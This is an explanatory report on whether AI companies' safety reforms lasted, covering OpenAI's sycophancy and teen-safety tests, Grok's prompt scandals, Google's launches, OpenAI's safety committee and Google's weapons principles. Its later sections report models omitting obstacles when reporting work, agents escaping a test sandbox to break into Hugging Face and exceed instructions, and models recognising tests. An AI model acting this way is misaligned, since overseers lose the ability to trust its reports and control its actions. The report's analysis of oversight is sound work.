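- Staff would improve the automated tests and A/B experiments, and check more closely whether models followed the Model Spec.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

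The promise to block launches matters most, because it addresses the decision that went wrong in April. Under it, the testers' unease would have been a legitimate reason to wait. But managers kept wide discretion, since they could formally consider a problem and then decide that it wasn't serious enough. OpenAI did not say what score would stop a release. Its board already had a Safety and Security Committee that could delay launches, but an update that staff thought too minor to announce was unlikely to reach the committee.

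Three months later, Georgetown Law reported that outsiders still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had made the promised fixes. The company had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged independent verification. Former chief technologists of two American regulators helped write the brief, which also listed signs that safety work had been weakening before April. OpenAI had launched two products before publishing their safety reports, and the Financial Times had reported large cuts to the time and resources for safety testing. Adding a new test while giving testers less time may not make the process stricter.

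### Less flattery, by OpenAI's own measure

OpenAI did build the sycophancy test. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better, according to the GPT-5 system card released in August 2025. In a preliminary check of real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The comparison used GPT-4o after the rollback, so the improvement isn't due to an unusually bad baseline.

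OpenAI had also used its sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. A model trained on a score can learn to score well with that grader without improving much elsewhere, and OpenAI wrote the test, trained the model and reported the result. Sycophancy also fell in real conversations, which makes this less of a concern, though OpenAI graded those conversations too.

Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and within days OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5, so the company knowingly accepted this problem to keep its customers happy. There was a reasonable case for doing so, since adults had asked for a model they knew and OpenAI had already removed the worst version. When the company then made GPT-5 warmer, it said it had seen no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. In April it had changed a model's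 personality without testing for sycophancy, so on this point the reform seems to have changed how OpenAI released updates.

Later results are harder to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of hallucination, deception and mental health conversations, but its contents list has no separate heading for sycophancy under model safety, health, hallucinations or alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of the model released in November 2026, has no heading on sycophancy either, although it skips results that look as expected. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally or count it under other headings. Without regular scores from the same test, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement of August 2025 lasted.

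Outside studies suggest that the problem has shrunk to about the industry's average but hasn't disappeared. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models on personal and workplace conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was in between. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found flattery and excessive agreement in conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on average across 30 tasks. That average combines the two models, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 flattered less. Neither study repeated OpenAI's test, and the second used another AI model to rate the conversations, so they show only roughly where OpenAI stands and can't confirm how much it improved.

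### The test that was missing in August

OpenAI had acknowledged in May that its release process didn't test for emotional reliance either, and it launched GPT-5 in August still without such a test.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Neither test existed when the August model came out, so OpenAI ran both on it afterwards and compared the results with those of a version released on 3 October.

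| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (higher is better) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (higher is better) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Instructions for self-harm (higher is better) | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The August model gave a response that broke OpenAI's policies on 73% of the mental health prompts. OpenAI had built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, so this figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT failed distressed users. Choosing cases this way also makes later models look better, because chatbots vary their answers and even the August model would probably pass some of the prompts it had failed on a second try. OpenAI's broader estimate was that the October update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. On the new tests, the cut was 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance.

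The improvement still looks large, but it came after release. The problem closely resembled the April failure, since OpenAI had listed validating doubts and reinforcing negative emotions among the faults of the sycophantic update. A sycophancy test evidently wasn't enough to reveal how the model treated someone losing touch with reality. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the October update. Adam Raine's family had sued OpenAI over his death before the new tests arrived, and the company may have hurried to finish the update as much because of the lawsuit as because of anything it promised in May.

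The hallucination rate rose slightly in the same update, and hallucination was on the list of problems that could block a launch. Few people would have wanted OpenAI to hold back the October model for that reason, given how much safer it was for people in distress. Any workable release rule has to allow some trade-offs like this. OpenAI's rule would be easier to trust if the company published how large a decline it would accept.

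### GPT-6 Luna's lower scores

A year later, OpenAI accepted a more worrying decline when it released a version of GPT-6 Luna to free ChatGPT users in October 2026. On a test of how the model handles sexual content with users under 18, Luna scored 0.904, down from its predecessor's 0.984. The share of unsafe answers rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%.

OpenAI described tests of this kind in the Astra system card a month earlier. The tests take some of their hardest examples from real use, including attempts to trick the model, and check whether the model follows stricter rules for teenagers. So Luna's score doesn't mean that one in ten teenagers who mention sex will get an unsafe answer. OpenAI also warns that its policies, graders and test prompts change over time, which can make scores from different system cards impossible to compare. But if the two models faced the same few hundred prompts,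 a gap of eight percentage points would be far too large to be due to chance.

A model can sometimes score lower because it is more useful. A chatbot that refused every question mentioning sex would get a perfect score on this test but wouldn't help a 16-year-old asking about contraception. To defend Luna on these grounds, OpenAI would need to show that Luna answered more harmless questions than its predecessor. The trade-off seems avoidable, at least for a more powerful model such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI built new protections for teenagers into Astra's training, and Astra did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas of the under-18 tests, including sexual content. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests, although that result wasn't specific to teenagers.

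ChatGPT also has protections outside the model, such as limits on the sensitive content teenagers can see. These might stop some of Luna's wrong answers. But OpenAI ran Astra's under-18 tests with its teenage protections switched on. If it tested Luna the same way, Luna's 0.904 already includes the benefit of at least some of them. Any protection for teenagers also depends on identifying them, which OpenAI's age-prediction software doesn't always do.

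OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* introduced the predecessor to ChatGPT as a replacement for GPT-5.5 Instant about two months before the new Luna. When models change that often, a company can hold one back for a few weeks and leave the previous version running. OpenAI could have kept the predecessor, which was safer, for teenagers while it worked on Luna, so a delay would have been less of a problem than for a company with nothing else to offer.

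OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the October versions, has a section on users under 18, so the company had measured how the model treated them by the time it published the card. OpenAI added an update to Luna's system card on 29 October, according to its *Deployment safety* page, and announced new protections for teenagers the next day, according to its *Safety* news page. If either one dealt with the weakness, teenagers had already used the weaker model for about three weeks. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found in outside testing that ChatGPT for Teens consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay but that other protections failed. The assessment came out on the same day as Luna's system card, so it is weak evidence about the new model.

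Before Luna, OpenAI had released another model after noticing that it had become more permissive about sex. In December 2025 the company observed that GPT-5.2 refused fewer requests for mature content, especially sexualised text, according to *OpenAI says new model GPT-5.2 is safer for mental health* (2025). The change apparently didn't affect users OpenAI knew were underage. OpenAI was planning its adult mode at the time and may not have considered the change a failure. That explanation doesn't apply to Luna, whose lower score came from a test of how it treats minors.

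### What OpenAI's tests did stop

Some of OpenAI's checks have led it to change a model before release. While preparing GPT-6.2, the company found that its two new models had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help. Before launch, it made them refuse more high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial fix. But OpenAI was testing for jailbreaks long before the flattery episode, so little of the credit belongs to the reforms of May 2025.

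The same launch also shows how much discretion those reforms left OpenAI. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, under the heading "Blocker Deception", that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles when reporting on their work. An AI agent might, for example, not mention that it never found a file it needed. OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, but it released the models anyway. It said that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions, so it had done something about the problem where it probably mattered most.

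After what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI also began requiring models to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them. It began monitoring the work its models did and paused any that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI then simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a promise to formally consider something, these checks had immediate consequences for OpenAI's own engineers.

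All such tests may be less reliable for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. If a model behaves better under test than in ordinary use, it could pass a launch-blocking test without being safe. A company could then keep every promise about testing and still unknowingly release an unsafe model.

### Grok's changing instructions

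xAI's promises dealt with a much narrower problem. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on X, including replies to people who had asked about baseball. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation and had got around the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

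A similar incident had occurred in February, when xAI blamed an employee for giving Grok an unapproved instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A stricter review rule was a sensible response to the two incidents, and it could have prevented both if xAI had enforced it earlier.

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Adolf Hitler. In its apology, xAI said that an update to the code around the model had given Grok outdated instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. Grok was instructed not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it wrote extremist replies to extremist posts.

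xAI didn't describe the July update as unauthorised. A rule that every change needs a colleague's approval is useful against a rogue employee, but it does little good if the colleague reads a bad instruction and sees nothing wrong with it. xAI would have needed to try the new instructions on a few hundred hostile posts and read the replies before using them on X. Since the trouble came from Grok copying the people it was answering, even a small trial would probably have exposed it.

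The other two promises helped only after the problem had started. Because xAI had published Grok's prompt, outsiders could see that the company had recently added a line telling the chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and they could see when it removed the line. That made it harder for xAI to keep its explanation vague, but it hadn't led anyone to prevent the problem. The day-and-night monitoring team should have caught the problem quickly, but the public account kept using the faulty instructions for sixteen hours. Nobody outside xAI knows how much longer that would have lasted without the team.

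The promises of May 2025 had little bearing on Grok's next major scandal. From late December 2025 into January 2026, X users used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. X first restricted the image tool to paying subscribers. Later, as regulators in several countries were starting to investigate, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

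No employee had to break a rule for Grok to post the January images, and nobody could have learned from a published prompt what the image tool could do. Monitors could have noticed the images only after Grok had posted them. A test that the tool had to pass before launch would have exposed the problem in minutes, because asking it to undress somebody in a photograph is one of the first things a tester would try. xAI also had a warning in August 2025, when The Verge reported that Grok's video tool had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift for a journalist who hadn't asked for nudity. xAI was advertising a "spicy" setting at the time, so it is hard to believe that sexual images of real people came as a complete surprise. xAI therefore seems more likely to have accepted the risk than to have missed it, though only internal test results or messages could establish that.

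### Gemini's pictures and Google's pizza glue

In August 2024, Google ended its pause on Gemini's pictures of people, and the original failure doesn't appear to have returned on a similar scale. The new checks may have helped, but newspapers had already printed Gemini's pictures of dark-skinned Nazi-era soldiers, so any competent engineer would have tried the same prompt before switching the feature back on, even without a new procedure.

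A better test of the reforms is whether Google noticed the next problem before the public did. On 14 May 2024, weeks after Pichai's memo on standard launch requirements, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a model, above search results for everyone in the United States. Within about ten days, people were sharing a summary that recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza and another that advised eating a small rock every day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

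Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, replied in a blog post on 30 May that the company had tested AI Overviews extensively, with red-teaming, samples of typical searches and trials on real traffic. She said hardly anyone had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so the model had little serious material to summarise. Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It got better at recognising nonsensical questions, relied less on satire and forum posts, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of search.

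Whether this counts as a repeat depends on how broadly one defines the failure. Gemini had drawn the wrong people because of how engineers tuned it, while AI Overviews had treated jokes as fact. The two products needed different fixes, and a test for one problem would not have found the other. But in both cases Google's reviewers had approved a feature without trying the kinds of request that made it look ridiculous, and better launch reviews were supposed to fix that weakness. The new requirements may have come too late to affect AI Overviews, since they were less than a month old when it launched and volunteers had been trying an earlier version for a year.

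Reid also reported that AI Overviews broke Google's content policies in fewer than one in seven million searches where a summary appeared. That figure leaves out summaries that were wrong but broke no policy. At a hypothetical volume of one billion summaries a week, that rate could still produce about 140 violations, and a single screenshot can cause a scandal. Reviewers can't test a billion questions before launch, so releasing a feature gradually and being able to switch it off quickly protect Google from such rare failures better than another round of approval would.

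## Can reviewers inside the companies stop a launch?

A worrying test result can stop a launch only if someone with enough authority acts on it. At OpenAI, a small board committee has that authority. The committee's chair has testified that it twice formally asked for models to be delayed. Reviewers lower down usually have much less power. In interviews from 2022 and 2023, ethics staff at technology companies said they could measure a problem, but product managers decided whether to fix it.

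### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company. Both had worked on its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike said OpenAI had let safety "take a backseat to shiny products", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included Sam Altman, who as chief executive was also responsible for the launches it would examine.

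In September 2024, OpenAI reorganised the committee. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. It also gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

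The committee works above a Safety Advisory Group of employees, which assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to management, according to OpenAI (2025).

The committee's powers became much clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change in return for a list of commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

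- The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The corporation must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over its safety and security actions.
- Committee members must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide, not shareholders' profits.
- The chair can't be a director of the for-profit corporation but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.
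- OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

Delaware's attorney general also secured a commitment to put public safety above shareholders' interests, according to Mondaq.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But the agreements made those powers harder to remove, because OpenAI now answers to public officials who can take it to court. Axon faced no similar threat when it broke its promise to consult its ethics board early.

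### Two requests for a delay

When O'Brien asked in late 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer, saying its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he answered under oath, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more data had held up releases many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by legal and AI policy groups that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony.

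This is strong evidence that reviewers inside an AI company have changed when models shipped. Kolter has an interest in making his committee look effective, but he was under oath, and OpenAI's records could prove him wrong. It's much harder to judge how important the delays were, because the public doesn't know which models they affected, why the committee asked for them or how long they lasted. Waiting two days for a missing test result is very different from holding back a dangerous model for three months. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that its requests caused them little inconvenience.

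Kolter's earlier refusal to say whether the committee had delayed a model was weak evidence either way. If he treats its work as confidential, he would have declined to answer in either case. The two delays could also have happened after the interview. OpenAI had a reason to publicise a delay, since critics doubted the committee's independence, but it may not have wanted customers to hear that a model with unresolved safety problems had been nearly ready to ship.

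### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI worried that it might do things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

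The delay came the day before Altman was due to open OpenAI's annual developer conference, where most companies would like to have a new model to show. The timing makes it more likely that the researchers' concerns were serious and that management listened to them.

But management also had other reasons to be careful, and the researchers might not have won the same argument a year earlier. A week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. AI executives were about to meet President Trump while their companies faced pressure over misuse of their models. The delay also hurt OpenAI less because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

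OpenAI credited its researchers with raising the concerns, not the board's committee, so this delay isn't evidence that the committee used its power.

### Problems that start before a launch

A committee that focuses on releases can miss harm a model does during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 AI agents took part.

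OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The company took a week after the attack to realise that its own models were responsible.

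No launch was under way, so a right to block launches would not have helped. The committee's responsibilities include model development, but the public doesn't know whether anyone told its members about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. The company also paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, and said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was therefore willing to stop expensive work, but only after a serious incident.

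The committee's members are part-time directors, who can't follow hundreds of tests without help. In 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. In September 2026 he and his co-authors at Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any dedicated staff. Calvin is not neutral, since he had campaigned on the restructuring and OpenAI had subpoenaed him. But OpenAI could easily answer the criticism by saying who works for the committee.

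The same report found that every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the for-profit board. The other committee members therefore have to ignore shareholders' interests when they judge a model's safety, but consider those interests on other business. The agreement with California required OpenAI to move a second director off the for-profit board by late October 2026, but OpenAI had not named that director by September.

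### Launching without asking

Even a binding veto can't stop a launch if managers can release a product without submitting it for review. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review AI systems before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India through its Bing search engine without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the users didn't know they were part of it.

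The New Yorker's account deserves weight because it draws on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, but it is a press report, not a finding by a court or regulator. If it's right, Microsoft could go ahead because it controlled Bing, and the board neither approved a bad launch nor lost an argument about one. Microsoft's staff may not have considered a limited test a release, but people in India were using the model.

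OpenAI's managers may have tried to avoid a review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Murati now runs another AI company, but she was testifying under oath.

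In both accounts, people outside the review body decided whether a model needed its approval. A company could prevent this by letting reviewers decide which deployments, including small public tests, count as releases, and by setting up its systems so that nobody can deploy a model without the reviewers' recorded approval. OpenAI's current committee may still be vulnerable to this problem, because OpenAI hasn't publicly defined which "safety and security" decisions need the committee's approval.

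### What ethics staff said about their work

Few reviewers sit on a board, and two interview studies describe ordinary employees' attempts to change AI products from inside companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers, and about 40 hours of observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people from eight companies between February and July 2023.

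Both studies mainly give the ethics workers' side, and product managers might remember the same disputes differently. Many people refused to take part in the first study because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so it may have missed some of the most serious disputes. The interviews took place before OpenAI's committee existed, so they are best read as a history of how launches worked then.

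Product teams often asked for advice too late. One scientist joined the work on a major launch three months before the shipping date and was told that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think", even though the company had clear ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure. That late, a team can add a filter but probably can't collect better data or retrain the model. One company rushed out a list of blocked words before some public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

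Ethics staff also struggled because companies gave product teams numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and harm to the public was much harder to count. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing the feature down. He couldn't recall ever seeing evidence that strong. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a team that got a fairness measure added to its company's A/B testing system, but product teams could still look at the result and do nothing.

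Reviewers had little formal power, so they depended on personal contacts, and frequent reorganisations disrupted these relationships. The intern had three bosses in three months. Several people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs shortly before or after the interview. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* also reports that its researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but this result would be surprising if ethics teams regularly had a say in launches.

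Objecting to a launch could damage an employee's career. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a serious problem close to a launch and have to become a whistleblower, with nobody to protect him. A former engineer said sometimes no vice president would defend her team when it got in the way of a launch. Interviewees said people from marginalised backgrounds often felt this pressure most, partly because their experience of discrimination made them feel obliged to speak up.

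These obstacles help explain why companies sometimes release products with problems their staff already know about. People working on generative AI at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that staff knew before release about some of the failures that later dominated the news. OpenAI's testers had similarly felt uneasy about GPT-4o before the company released the update that made it flatter users.

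### What did change products

Ethics staff were most successful when they could point to a legal risk. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a regulatory requirement, it would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement". But legal compliance took up time that teams had previously spent on other problems, such as explaining to users how a system worked.

Others presented ethical problems as faults in the product. One woman rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make something better. This approach should work well for a chatbot that invents facts, because customers dislike that too, but it's less promising for one that flatters people, since many of them enjoy it.

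Ahlawat and colleagues report that during a public crisis, companies wanted fast action and let ethics staff change models more forcefully than usual. This power was temporary, but some of the changes lasted. For example, during one high-risk period an engineer developed a way to tell different kinds of sensitive content apart, which grew into a broader project. A backlash can therefore change a product by strengthening reviewers who already work at the company, even if management announces no reform.

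Compulsory reviews also helped. Some companies had checkpoints before release where reviewers could insist on essential changes and schedule slower fixes for later versions. At one company, the review was voluntary at first, and staff had to ask team after team to take part until senior managers required it. Interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* valued a checklist for getting experts to talk with product teams, though they didn't think it would fix much by itself. A company that automates its risk reviews, as Meta has begun to do, could lose those conversations.

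Reviewers still had to compromise. Before one generative AI launch, an ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive requests and answers because it feared misuse. The product team refused to limit a feature it considered an exciting selling point, but accepted the stricter limits in other parts of the system.

A manager who worked on fairness said that when a fix had no legal benefit and would clearly hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road".

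### Designing a stronger board

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the problem into five choices: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has. The paper offers a set of options rather than a single design. Each choice would help with some of the obstacles that ethics staff described.

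A board whose responsibilities begin at the design stage would solve much of the problem of late consultation. A few interviewees already worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and committee approval for sensitive uses.

Making reviewers' decisions binding would address the complaint that product managers always have the last word, but it would not have helped in India, where Microsoft reportedly didn't wait for a decision.

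The board's legal form affects how easily managers can weaken it. Product executives can dissolve an internal ethics team in a reorganisation, but they can't dissolve a separate organisation or a committee of directors. On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is a reasonable compromise between independence and access, because Kolter has a right to see what the for-profit directors see without sitting on their board.

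Board members who don't work for the company would take less personal risk by objecting to a launch. Employees who first notice a problem would still be at risk unless they could report it to the board without their managers finding out. With money and staff, the board could check test results itself instead of relying on a briefing from the people who want to launch.

These choices do little to change product teams' targets. A manager whose promotion depends on shipping by June has good reason to tell the board as little as possible, however well the company designs it. One ethics worker had heard early in his career that getting the chief executive to make an ethics goal one of the company's main measures of success "would have just changed everything". But it is hard to find a measure that a team can meet only by reducing the harm.

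### Influence without a veto

Reviewers may not need a veto if they can change a product before anyone sets a launch date. Ethics workers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* reported good experiences when teams consulted them while a product was still an idea. Where reviews were compulsory, product teams expected difficult questions and had to think about possible harms in advance. Kolter's testimony suggests that reviewers can also delay a launch without formally objecting. He said the committee's requests for information held up more models than its formal requests for delay did.

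Some ethics workers didn't want a veto. One scientist was frustrated that product teams cut corners to move faster but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. On this view, a reviewer's job is to make sure managers understand the risk before they accept it.

But Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff sometimes narrowed their requests in advance because they expected product teams to refuse. A lack of objections can therefore mean that reviewers have given up. If so, their private notes should contain worries they never raised. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* reports that a director at one large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical issues "rarely surface" around launches. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company, including the part he worked in, for racial bias in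 its algorithms.

Early advice probably works better when reviewers can delay the launch later, because the product team then has more reason to take their concerns seriously. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams had a stronger negotiating position at companies with an established release process, although people there still disputed who owned the decision.

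## Do published principles hold when they become costly?

Reviewers have a stronger case against a launch if it would break a rule the company has published, but the company can usually rewrite the rule. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and deleted the promise in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened published limits too. But companies don't always abandon their principles. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, and the Pentagon began moving its classified work to other companies.

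### The protest came before the principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, partly to help the military find targets. Google's contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract.

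Google confirmed its decision to end its part in Maven a few days before it published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, AP reported, so the principles can't have caused it. The protest almost certainly led to the decision, as Gizmodo reported at the time that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told staff the backlash was terrible for the company.

Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over Google's role in Maven, and by September 2026 the programme's software had more than 100,000 military users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The protest changed what Google supplied, but it doesn't seem to have delayed the military for long.

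### Four things Google would not build

Google's AI principles listed four "Applications we will not pursue": technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything contrary to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions (Coldewey, 2018, *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*).

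The wording gave Google a lot of discretion. The weapons limit covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, so Google could argue that it didn't apply to a general-purpose model that soldiers happened to use. Google also warned on the page that the list "may evolve". Pichai said the company would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue (BetaNews, *Google says it will continue to work with the military on AI*, 2018).

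### What Google turned down and what it accepted

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI Principles. This is the best evidence that the principles cost Google something, because JEDI was worth far more than the Maven contract.

But Google also said that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. The Pentagon planned to choose a single winner, and Google said it would have bid for some of the work if several companies could have shared it. In December 2022, Google won a share of JEDI's $9 billion successor, which the Pentagon had split among four companies. Google's principles, including the weapons limit, had not changed, so commercial reasons probably explain much of the 2018 withdrawal.

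A smaller civilian case is more convincing evidence that principles can hold. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google had turned away a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide who should get loans. Staff had debated the project for weeks and feared that the system would reproduce racial and gender bias, which they were supposed to avoid under the company's principles. Google gave up the business even though there was apparently no public campaign against the project.

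Google also accepted contracts that many employees thought its principles ruled out. Under Project Nimbus, a cloud contract signed in 2021, it supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Google has said Nimbus is not aimed at weapons or intelligence work. When employees held sit-ins against the contract in April 2024, Google fired about 50 people. The principles hadn't changed since 2018, but management had become much less willing to give in to staff.

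Google never published a full list of the contracts it refused under the principles, so it is unclear how much weapons work the limits kept it out of.

### Google deletes the limits

The four exclusions were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to an archived copy cited in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025), but were gone on 4 February. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and still mentions international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but doesn't explicitly rule out weapons or any kind of surveillance.

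Google's reasons in *Responsible AI* were that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people used, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. Google also cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead and that companies should help support national security.

If democracies need AI for their defence, a careful company that refuses to help may leave the work to a careless one, and Maven did continue without Google. This is a serious argument for doing defence work. But it doesn't explain why Google also dropped its promise to avoid surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, because a company could help defend a democracy and still keep that promise.

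Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, pointed out that Hassabis had co-written the post announcing the removal.

### Gemini goes to the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that included "warfighting" and military intelligence (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a Gemini-based platform for its staff. It had 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to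 1.5 million*), and it added ChatGPT and Grok in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Google still refused at least one military project. In February 2026, after advancing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, it withdrew. Google cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reported that records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. If the review led to the withdrawal, Google's reviewers stopped its work on a weapons project a year after the company deleted its published limit on weapons.

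The 2025 rewrite may help explain this. Google said it would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on general-purpose, widely available technology. Software for commanding drone swarms is custom work, unlike access to Gemini.

Two months later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". They signed at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). That day, news had broken of a letter in which more than 560 employees urged Pichai to refuse.

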